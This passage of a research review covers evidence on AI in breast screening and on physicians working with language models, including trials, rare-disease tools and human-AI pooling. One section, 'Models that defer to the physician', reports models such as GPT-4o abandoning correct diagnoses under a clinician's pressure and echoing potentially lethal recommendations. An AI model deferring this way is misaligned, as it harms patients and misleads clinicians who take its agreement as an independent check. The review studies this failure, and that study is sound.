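The largest of these studies is PRAIM, which used Vara's software in the German screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study, which included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert appeared only if a radiologist had judged the examination to be normal. Radiologists made the final decision on every examination.

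After adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalled slightly fewer women with it. The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some used it to get through the examinations with a normal tag and then switched back to their usual viewer for the harder ones. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with the software and 6.0 without it, and recalls were higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for who read each examination and whether it had a normal tag. They also ran several checks, including one on a sham intervention that should have shown no effect and showed almost none. Even with this careful correction,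 the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of the disease. This raises the same question about unnecessary treatment as in MASAI.

The safety net seems to have worked well. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of the cancers in the group that used the software. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who judged first changed only 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. Perhaps the German radiologists were more willing to reconsider because the alerts were rare and appeared only when the software's confidence was very high. Later follow-up was needed to find out how many of the women behind the 1,156 rejected alerts had cancer.

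PRAIM also indicates what radiologists add when they read examinations that the software tagged as normal. In the software group, the software tagged 154,891 women's examinations as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or about 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer, compared with about six in the group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower.

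However, the 20 cancers may understate what a radiologist could find. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 women whose examinations the software had classed as normal, nearly twice the rate in the software group. Radiologists who used the software may have relied on the normal tag and looked less carefully, as they spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination with that tag and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. This is only weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the groups were self-selected. At the control group's rate, radiologists using the software would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20, still only about 2% of the cancers in their group.

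### Screening with no radiologist in 2026

A prospective Spanish study published in March 2026 tested a workflow in which software cleared some mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers applied both this workflow and standard double reading to 31,301 women in Córdoba. In the new workflow, examinations that the software, Transpara, rated as low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the others with its help. This cut the reading workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%.

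Since every woman also had standard reading, the researchers could count the cancers that each method missed. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, reports that the new workflow missed 11 and double reading missed 54. For most of the 11, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer. The extra cancers that the new workflow found must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with the software's support, so the study doesn't show that leaving examinations unread finds more cancers.

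Norwegian researchers reached a less favorable estimate in a study of stored 3D mammograms. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that the study's triage rule would cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

Regulators have begun to allow this kind of use. In October 2025, Vara received a European certificate for its software to act as an independent second reader. On 2 September 2026, the company announced another certificate, which lets the software report clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). At least one radiologist must still read each remaining examination, and the new certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms.

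The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* rightly points out that Vara cites PRAIM as the foundation for the certificate, although radiologists in PRAIM read every examination. PRAIM's no-reader figures were calculated afterwards, and nobody yet knows how a programme performs when radiologists leave more than half of the mammograms unread.

A certificate lets a company sell the software for this purpose but doesn't require anyone to use it. Vara says that some national guidelines do not yet permit it. ScreenPoint says that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use of Transpara. England is also moving more cautiously. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes EDITH, a trial intended to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. One of its leaders is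 Fiona Gilbert, who ran the CADET II trial of older marking software. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that at least one radiologist will read every image in the trial.

### Confident errors that nobody sees

The main danger of a no-reader stream is that no human sees the algorithm's most confident mistakes. A second radiologist may catch a cancer that the first overlooked, but if software clears the woman and nobody reads the images, the cancer goes undetected until it causes symptoms or until the next screening. Radiologists also differ in which cancers they tend to miss, whereas software that misjudges a certain kind of tumour will do so at every clinic that uses it.

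A threshold that was safe during testing can also become unsafe later. Dembrower and colleagues used older images to choose a threshold that would raise detection by 2%, but detection rose by at least twice that, an error that happened to benefit the women screened. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's software at 12 British sites, the scores had shifted so much that the threshold needed resetting. Software updates can also change the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an older version of one product gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and a newer one to 93.5%.

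Vara's answer is a monitoring system called ATMON, which the company says tracks each site's threshold settings, mammography equipment, and cancer detection and recall rates, and sends all examinations back to radiologists if the numbers go outside set limits. Vara presents this as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires, although The Next Web notes that the requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The oversight covers a clinic's totals, and nobody checks the individual woman's result.

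Totals can reveal a broken scanner or a badly wrong threshold, but are much less likely to reveal a modest rise in missed cancers. Suppose a clinic screens 20,000 women a year, finds about 124 cancers and leaves 12,000 examinations unread. At the rate in PRAIM's control group, about three of those 12,000 women would have a cancer that a radiologist could have found. If the software deteriorated and missed three times as many, the clinic would find five or six fewer cancers that year. Nobody would notice the drop, because the annual total varies by about 11 through chance.

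Having radiologists read a random sample of the unread examinations would not help much either, because at the same rate they would find about two cancers per 10,000 examinations. Pooling data from many clinics makes both checks more sensitive if the clinics use the same software version and similar equipment.

Interval cancers are a more direct test, because a programme can link its records to a cancer registry and re-examine the earlier mammogram of each woman who developed one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* mentions the criteria that the British programme already uses to grade such cases. The same review could show how many of these mammograms the software had cleared and how many of the cancers were visible at the time. But interval cancers can take two years or more to appear, and until then the software would keep clearing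 women under the same threshold.

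## Physicians using language models compared with the models alone

A mammography program shows every radiologist the same score for a given examination, but a language model's output depends on what the physician types. The physician decides how much of the case to enter, what to ask, whether to ask again and which parts of the reply to use. A physician using a model can therefore do badly by asking a poor question or by misjudging a good answer.

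The answers are open-ended too. A physician might write several possible diagnoses, the evidence for each, and a plan for tests and treatment. Researchers score these answers with a rubric, a list of the points that experts think a good answer should contain. A score of 75% means the answer earned three-quarters of the available points, not that the physician diagnosed 75% of patients correctly.

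When a physician and an algorithm disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong and the physician has to choose. Two different treatment plans can both be useful, because each may include steps the other lacks, and a physician could improve on both just by merging them. But a rubric that rewards good points and ignores bad ones favours long answers, which language models produce easily.

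The "algorithm alone" also had more human help here than in mammography. In most of these studies, researchers gave the model a prompt they had prepared and a written case with the results of a physician's interview, examination and tests.

### GPT-4 in diagnosis and in treatment decisions

In a trial at the end of 2023, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or the usual sources only. Each had an hour for up to six cases adapted from real patients. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its estimated advantage over the unassisted physicians was 16 points, with a wide confidence interval (2 to 30) because the researchers had run it only three times on each case.

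Three transcripts are missing, but the other 22 physicians with access to GPT-4 all used it. Goh and colleagues suggest that the prompts may explain the gap. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, following published advice, and used it with every case. The physicians wrote theirs under time pressure. If they asked about single symptoms, as they might with a search engine, GPT-4 did not have the whole case and could not give the answer that scored 92%. That score would then reflect how GPT-4 performs when an expert writes the prompt.

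The results by experience fit this explanation but are too imprecise to confirm it. Among physicians who used language models more than once a month, those with GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it (−7 to 16). Among less frequent users, those with GPT-4 scored 0.5 points lower (−8 to 7).

Alternatively, the physicians may have seen good answers but dismissed them because they disagreed with them. Total scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since a physician gains nothing from good advice in either case.

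A second trial led by Goh, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), suggests that poor prompting is not the full explanation. It overlapped in time with the first trial and used the same model, and its 92 physicians received only basic training. This time the questions were mostly about management (which tests and treatments to choose), and the physicians received information about each patient in stages. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it.

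These physicians also wrote their own prompts, yet they got nearly all the benefit GPT-4 could offer. Perhaps specific questions about a patient are easier to pass on to a model than a whole diagnostic problem. The rubric may also have helped, because it didn't deduct points for wrong answers, so physicians could add GPT-4's suggestions without risking their score. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and longer answers tended to score higher. After the researchers adjusted for answer length, the gain shrank from 6.5 points to 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7). About the same share of answers had the potential to cause severe harm in both groups, 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

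### Two opinions and a combined summary

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix the problems of the 2023 trial by redesigning how physicians and GPT-4 exchange information. They tested 70 new physicians on the same six cases and rubric. The physicians pasted in the full text of each case, so GPT-4's analysis no longer depended on which details they chose to enter. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently and then compare its analysis with the physician's.

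The comparison was a table listing each candidate diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, GPT-4 or both), and brief comments on the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then question GPT-4 before submitting a final answer.

The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see GPT-4's analysis before giving their own (AI first) and 43 to answer with ordinary resources before seeing it (AI second). The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% without AI. The 3-point difference between the AI-first and AI-second groups was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which is a fairer comparison with the other figures than the median of 90% given in the paper's abstract.

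The study had no separate group without AI. The 75% is the average of the AI-second group's first answers. These physicians knew that GPT-4's opinion would follow, so they may have worked less carefully, as radiologists may have in the early tests of mammography software. They also looked at each case a second time, which could have improved their answers even without AI.

The combined table may not have caused the gain. The AI-first group could choose whether to open it and did at least as well as the AI-second group, who were supposed to see it automatically. GPT-4 failed to produce the table in about 10% of AI-second cases. Pasting in the whole case or the physicians' greater familiarity with chatbots could also explain why Everett's physicians gained more than those in the 2023 trial. In the 2023 trial, 14 of the 50 physicians had used a language model at most once, while only six of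 the 70 in Everett's trial had never used one.

Of the rubric's 19 points, 15 are for naming plausible diagnoses and listing findings for and against each. Only four are for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would directly affect a patient. GPT-4's lead of 16 percentage points in the 2023 trial amounts to about three rubric points, so it could have come entirely from fuller lists of evidence. In Everett's trial, however, the gain was largest on the four points for final diagnosis and next steps. After seeing GPT-4's analysis, physicians in the AI-second group improved their score on those points in 52 cases, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 83.

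Everett and colleagues report that neither group's score was statistically different from GPT-4's alone. This is weak evidence that the physicians matched it, because the figure for GPT-4 alone comes from only 30 answers, five for each of six cases. In the management trial, which had 25 such answers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the team and GPT-4 alone ran from 9.0 points worse to 7.2 points better, which gives an idea of the precision to expect. With so few answers, the test would probably not detect a loss or gain of several points from involving the physician. More answers on the same six cases would not show whether the result holds for other patients.

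To claim that the two performed equally well, the researchers would have needed to rule out any loss larger than a preset margin, as in the MASAI trial. Everett's team designed their trial to detect a difference of 10 points between the AI-first and AI-second groups, and they describe it as exploratory. GPT-4 also proposed seven next steps without ranking them, and the graders counted only the first three, so the scoring may have understated what it could do.

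The next table shows the share of GPT-4's advantage over unaided physicians that the teams captured in these trials. A share of 100% would mean that a team matched GPT-4 alone.

| Trial | Physicians without GPT-4 | Physicians with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | Share of the advantage captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh's second trial, management (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
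| Everett and colleagues, AI first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |

The shares in the last column are rough, because an error of a few points in the score for GPT-4 alone would change them greatly. They still vary widely even though all the trials used versions of GPT-4, so how physicians use a model and what researchers ask them to do evidently matter a lot.

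### Good suggestions that physicians left out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on whether physicians dismiss good advice. Its benchmark uses 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, at least three physicians rated possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit, by how much good or harm each would do. They rated 4,249 actions in total.

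Unlike the rubric in the management trial, this one penalises bad suggestions. The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A plan must have both to score well. Wu and colleagues also weight the actions by the harm a mistake could cause, so a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

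The 2026 version of the paper includes a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, carried out that April. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial AI products. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than without it, but those who used AI still scored below leading models working alone.

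Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent GPT-5.4 any messages, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case. Those who wrote more messages did not score higher. Wu and colleagues compared the transcripts with the physicians' final plans and found that the plans left out many appropriate actions GPT-5.4 had suggested. Poor prompting cannot explain these omissions, because the physicians had received the useful suggestions.

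The physicians had also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had not suggested. The researchers therefore worked out what each physician's plan would have been with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions added. These combined plans scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or GPT-5.4's suggestions alone.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose ten actions are appropriate and equally important. A physician thinks of five. GPT-5.4 suggests seven of these ten, including four the physician already has, plus one inappropriate action of equal weight.

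| Plan | Appropriate actions | Inappropriate actions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Physician who adopts one of the three new appropriate actions | 6 | 0 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 7 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Everything from both | 8 | 1 | 0.84 |

The physician in the second row improved with AI and avoided its mistake, but would have scored higher by accepting everything the AI suggested. Accepting everything would not have scored higher if the one inappropriate action could cause severe harm, because the scoring would then give that action far more weight.

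The reconstruction shows that the physicians and GPT-5.4 contributed different information. It does not show that physicians are good at choosing among suggestions, because the combined plan keeps everything on the model's list and lets physicians only add to it. It also compares the combined plans with GPT-5.4 as these physicians used it, often after one or two short messages, so it does not establish that the plans would beat GPT-5.4 working from the full case with the researchers' prompt, or the specialised medical systems that topped the benchmark.

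The physicians may have left things out for reasons that the scoring did not take into account. The raters considered medical harm to the patient but not cost or inconvenience, so an extra test counted against a plan only if it was medically doubtful. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their automated grader penalised omissions strictly. A physician who left out "return if symptoms get worse" because it seemed too obvious would lose points. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which busy generalists may not see as part of a written plan, although the physicians were instructed to be complete.

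Omissions are still a danger. Failures to recommend something important accounted for more than 80% of the potentially severe errors across the AI systems tested alone. A physician checking a model's plan would need to notice what is missing, which is harder than judging what is there. Another model can sometimes help. When Wu and colleagues had one model revise another's answer, the result was on average 2.6 percentage points better than when a model revised its own, probably because different models make different mistakes. But the order of the models mattered, and a weak final reviewer could make the answer worse.

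### Rare diseases

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested physicians on conditions that most of them would seldom or never have seen, whereas the physicians in the trials above already knew a good deal about their cases. They trained a model called RaDaR on about 49,000 published case reports and 105,000 artificial ones. They randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose five cases each, using internet search either alone or with RaDaR. Seventy-six completed the trial.

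All the physicians first answered from memory, and the two groups were correct in 11.5% and 13.3% of cases. The control group then used an internet search, and its accuracy rose to 28.0%. The other group used both an internet search and RaDaR and reached 49.4%, a difference of 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), without taking longer. This gain is much larger than in the GPT-4 trials, as one might expect when physicians know so little at the start.

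The trial measured augmentation but not synergy, because the researchers did not report how RaDaR alone did on the same cases. In a separate test on 211 patients from the hospital that supplied the trial cases, RaDaR's first five suggestions included the correct diagnosis 66.9% of the time. That suggests the physicians could have benefited more from RaDaR, but the cases may have differed, and the physicians also had to recognise the correct diagnosis in a list of five, which the test of RaDaR did not require.

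Physicians were also more confident in their wrong diagnoses when they used RaDaR. They reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of incorrect diagnoses with RaDaR and 27.1% without it. This matters because a physician who doubts a diagnosis is likely to order another test or call a specialist, while a confident one may stop looking. A hospital that counted only correct diagnoses would see a large improvement and miss this effect. The analysis was exploratory, though, and the two groups got different cases wrong. The cases that physicians still got wrong with RaDaR may have been harder, but harder cases would probably make them less confident.

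### Models that defer to the physician

A physician's answers can also influence the model's. Everett's team noticed this in their trial's transcripts. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted in the case and their own answers together. GPT-4 was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering theirs, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 29 cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where it had not been given a physician's opinion.

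*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in simulations with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first analysed a case alone. It then received the same case with notes from a simulated clinician, still with instructions to reach its own conclusions. Some notes came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. Others omitted the diagnosis and recommended unhelpful or dangerous next steps.

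With the expert's notes, the models included the correct diagnosis in their lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain was probably copying, since the notes contained the answer. With the misleading notes, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, but the drop varied widely, from 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, to almost nothing for versions of Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated, at least once in 20 attempts, 78% of the recommendations that expert raters thought could kill a patient.

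The researchers then had the simulated clinician argue with the models. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, the model changed its answer every time. It also changed its answer 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 with extended reasoning changed its answer far less often, accepting about 27% of the correct arguments and 6% of the wrong ones.

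These figures imply that a model's agreement can be weak evidence that a physician is right. Suppose a physician and a model disagree, one of them is right, and the physician thinks each is equally likely to be. The physician then argues for their answer, and the model switches to it. GPT-4o is almost as likely to switch when the physician is wrong as when the physician is right, so the physician's confidence should rise only from 50% to about 51%. GPT-5 is about four times as likely to switch when the physician is right as when the physician is wrong, so confidence should rise to about 80%. However, GPT-5 would also reject most of the physician's valid corrections.

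A physician who types a diagnosis into a language model may treat the model's agreement as an independent second opinion, without realising that it partly reflects the diagnosis they entered. Radiologists seem to make a similar mistake when they count the evidence in an X-ray twice, but here the physician creates the overlap.

Lopez and colleagues found that starting the clinician's notes with a statement of uncertainty largely restored the accuracy that the three models they tested had lost to misleading notes. The models still benefited from expert notes. The most dangerous recommendations were harder to suppress, particularly with GPT-5. The researchers also advise getting the model's opinion before entering the physician's if the model tends to conform.

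Showing the model's opinion to the physician first could reverse the problem, since physicians defer more to advice they see before forming their own view. Hospital software could avoid both effects by running the model in a separate session and hiding its answer until the physician has recorded an opinion. Everett's AI-second procedure was meant to keep the two opinions independent in this way, but it put both into the same conversation.

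### Written cases and live patients

In a written case, someone has already done much of a physician's work by deciding which symptoms matter, examining the patient and ordering tests. Everett and colleagues note that language models may also have an unfair advantage in this format because their training texts include many similar case summaries. Good results on written cases therefore do not show that a model could get the same information from a patient.

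Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, created 150 artificial primary care cases in Polish and had physicians and AI systems interview simulated patients before giving a diagnosis. Doctorina, a system built on several language models, named the reference diagnosis first in 82.0% of cases, compared with 57.0% for eight physicians. Four general-purpose models scored between 66.7% and 78.7%.

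This suggests that the models' advantage does not depend entirely on receiving a complete case. But some of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina, and the physicians could not examine anyone, whereas doctors who see patients in person also learn from how they walk or breathe. The study did not test physicians working with Doctorina, so it does not show whether a physician would have improved its answers or made them worse.

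A trial with real patients is much harder to run, and its most important outcomes are the least sensitive to the tool. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between measuring something closely connected to the model, such as the quality of a treatment plan, and measuring something that matters more to patients, such as deaths, which also depend on many other things.

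*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. It ran at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients on their own but are not physicians, to use the electronic record with or without a language model. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the officers' typed notes (Michigan Public, 2026).

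The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment, the odds of treatment failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither the slightly higher unadjusted rate with the tool nor the lower adjusted odds is convincing evidence of an effect. The researchers found no sign that the tool had harmed patients.

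According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the tool did improve the officers' notes and recommendations. This is compatible with the result for patients, since most people who visit a primary care clinic get better within two weeks whatever the clinician does, which left few failures to prevent. The interval also includes both a reduction of nearly half in the odds of failure and a small increase. And a better decision about a slow disease might take months or years to benefit the patient.

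In one such decision, reported by Michigan Public, a clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates why the trial could not easily have tested the model alone. AI Consult checks what the officer has typed, so somebody had to listen to the child's heart first.

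## Whether the team beats its better member

In each of the GPT-4 trials, physicians who used the model scored lower on average than the model alone. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that this usually happens when the AI is the better performer, and that the team tends to do better than either alone when the person is.

### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team. They found 106 in 74 papers, with 370 comparisons in total. Some experiments scored accuracy and others scored errors or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common unit, Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around their average), with a small correction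 for experiments with few participants. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

Teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, that is about six points, enough for the average person with AI to outscore roughly three-quarters of people without it. But teams did worse than their better member alone by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39), or about two points on the same test. Statistical checks suggested that researchers more readily publish favourable results when comparing teams with people alone, so 0.64 may be too high. The checks found no such problem with the 0.23 figure.

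The results varied far more than chance would explain, and depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the team outperformed the person alone by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, classifying pictures of birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. The last column of the table shows how often a person would be right if they always knew whether to trust their own judgment or the AI's, assuming that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated.

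| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Perfect choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The last column gives this some support. People got about two-thirds of the possible gain over working alone with the birds (9 points of 14), but less than half with the hotel reviews (14 of 33).

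Much of the contrast has a simpler cause, though, which is that the team is compared with its better member. Any improvement on the person counts as synergy when the person is better alone, but when the AI is better, the person must first improve enough to match it. The participants gained more from the AI on the hotel reviews than on the birds, but they gained 14 points and needed 18 to match it. Across the meta-analysis, too, an AI that was better than people raised their performance, by 0.74. The loss of 0.54 is therefore compatible with people making good use of a better AI, though not good enough to justify giving them the final decision.

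### How far the average can be trusted

Only some of the participants were doctors. Many others were students or crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). The type of participant made no statistically significant difference to synergy, and neither did showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer.

The narrow range of arrangements is a more serious limit. A person made the final decision in nearly all of the systems, so the meta-analysis mainly measures how well that arrangement works. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the confidence interval (−0.42 to 0.87) allows for a large loss or a large gain. Results also depended on the type of task. When people chose from fixed options, as in most diagnostic experiments, teams did worse than their better member by 0.27. When people produced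 something open-ended, such as a text or an image, teams did better by 0.19, although that gain was not statistically significant on its own. Writing a treatment plan is more like the open-ended tasks.

Comparing a team with the higher of its members' two measured scores can also make the team look worse than it is. Suppose that a person, an AI and their team each have a true accuracy of 80%, and that chance typically shifts each measured score by three points. The higher of the two solo scores will average about 81.7%, so the team will seem about 1.7 points worse. Some experiments in the meta-analysis scored people on as few as 15 images, where a single answer changes a person's score by almost seven points. This bias is largest when the two members are about equally good, and it nearly disappears when one is much better. It could account for part of the overall −0.23 but probably for little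 of the −0.54.

Picking the better member also requires knowing which one it is. A hospital that has not tested an algorithm on its own patients doesn't know this. Using the team protects the hospital from relying on the worse member alone, because the team's accuracy usually falls between those of its two members.

### Clinical studies

Medicine seems to follow the general pattern. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the team rarely outperforms both the clinician and the AI working alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) similarly found that physicians improved most on the rarest diseases, where they had been least accurate alone.

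Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they first made their own judgement. This fits the experiment with veterinary radiologists, who hardly revised their answers once they had recorded them. A first opinion formed without the AI is still valuable information, although these results seem to count against the advice to think first. The problem arises at the next step, when the person who holds that opinion has to decide whether to give it up. Liu and colleagues' finding also comes from comparing different studies, which may differ in more than the timing of the advice.

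The evidence on language models is thinner. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians using these models. They report that the team did not consistently beat the model alone in studies that tested the clinician alone, the model alone and the two together. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

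Some studies have found that the team beats its better member. In 2020 Philipp Tschandl and colleagues reported that clinicians with good AI support diagnosed skin lesions more accurately than either clinicians or the AI alone. The same clinicians did worse when the AI was wrong. Skin lesions suit this kind of teamwork partly because trained clinicians already diagnose them fairly accurately, so any lead the AI has is small enough for them to make up.

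### Pooling separate opinions

Other researchers have achieved synergy by taking the final choice away from the individual. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used a rule to combine the diagnoses of physicians and language models. The data included more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases with known answers (Max Planck Society, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*). The researchers simulated groups of physicians, groups drawn from five leading models, and mixed groups. Groups of models outperformed 85% of the individual physicians, but mixed groups did best. Adding one model to a group of physicians, or one physician to a group of models, substantially improved the result.

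To count votes on an open question, a computer has to recognise that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same answer. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, developed an automatic way to do this and tested it on 1,333 cases, each of which ten people had diagnosed independently. Pooling those diagnoses raised accuracy substantially with no AI diagnostician involved, so part of the benefit of a mixed group comes from having several opinions.

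The rest comes from combining opinions that are wrong on different cases. A second vote adds nothing if both diagnosticians make the same mistakes, but if their mistakes are unrelated, one is often right where the other is wrong. Open questions also usually have many wrong answers and only one right one, so correct votes are more likely to agree than incorrect ones. Zöller and colleagues found that when the models failed, physicians often knew the answer.

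They tested only diagnosis, and only on written cases. A small 2025 study by Lam and colleagues found a similar result when a model did the combining. They gave several models 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Adding one physician's list of possible diagnoses sometimes improved a model's answer and sometimes made it worse, but adding the combined lists of several physicians consistently improved it. Some of that gain may come from copying the physicians' answers, as in the simulations by Lopez and colleagues, but copying from several physicians at once is itself a way of pooling their judgments.

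### Why the person who decides last misses the gain

*Beyond AI advice* directly compares pooling with the usual arrangement. In its pooling method, the "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI first judge the case separately. If they agree, their judgment is final; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's output breaks the tie. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI.

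The researchers simulated the tree with existing data from ten datasets, four of them medical, and compared it with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree did better in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The explanation lies in the third of cases where person and AI disagreed:

| When person and AI disagreed | A person who received the advice chose correctly | The tie-breaker chose correctly |
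|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed an opinion mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right. That protected them from bad advice, but they also missed most of the good advice, which was more common. A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend and only needs to be reasonably good at the task, without having to judge the AI's reliability.

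An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and that people respond to conflicting advice at the rates in the table. The figures below come from a probability calculation that assumes the two people's errors are unrelated once we know whether the AI is right. In the right-hand column, the AI tends to make errors on cases that people also find hard, so people are right on only 35% of the cases the AI gets wrong.

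| Arrangement | Errors of people and AI unrelated | Errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Person decides after seeing the advice | 84.5% | 83.9% |
| Two people and the AI, by majority | 92.8% | 89.2% |

The vote achieves synergy when errors are unrelated, while the advised person falls far short of it. If the errors overlap, even the vote is slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Errors in the real data seem to overlap considerably, because tie-breakers were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* reports that the tree narrowed the gap where advised people did worse than the AI alone, but not that it closed the gap.

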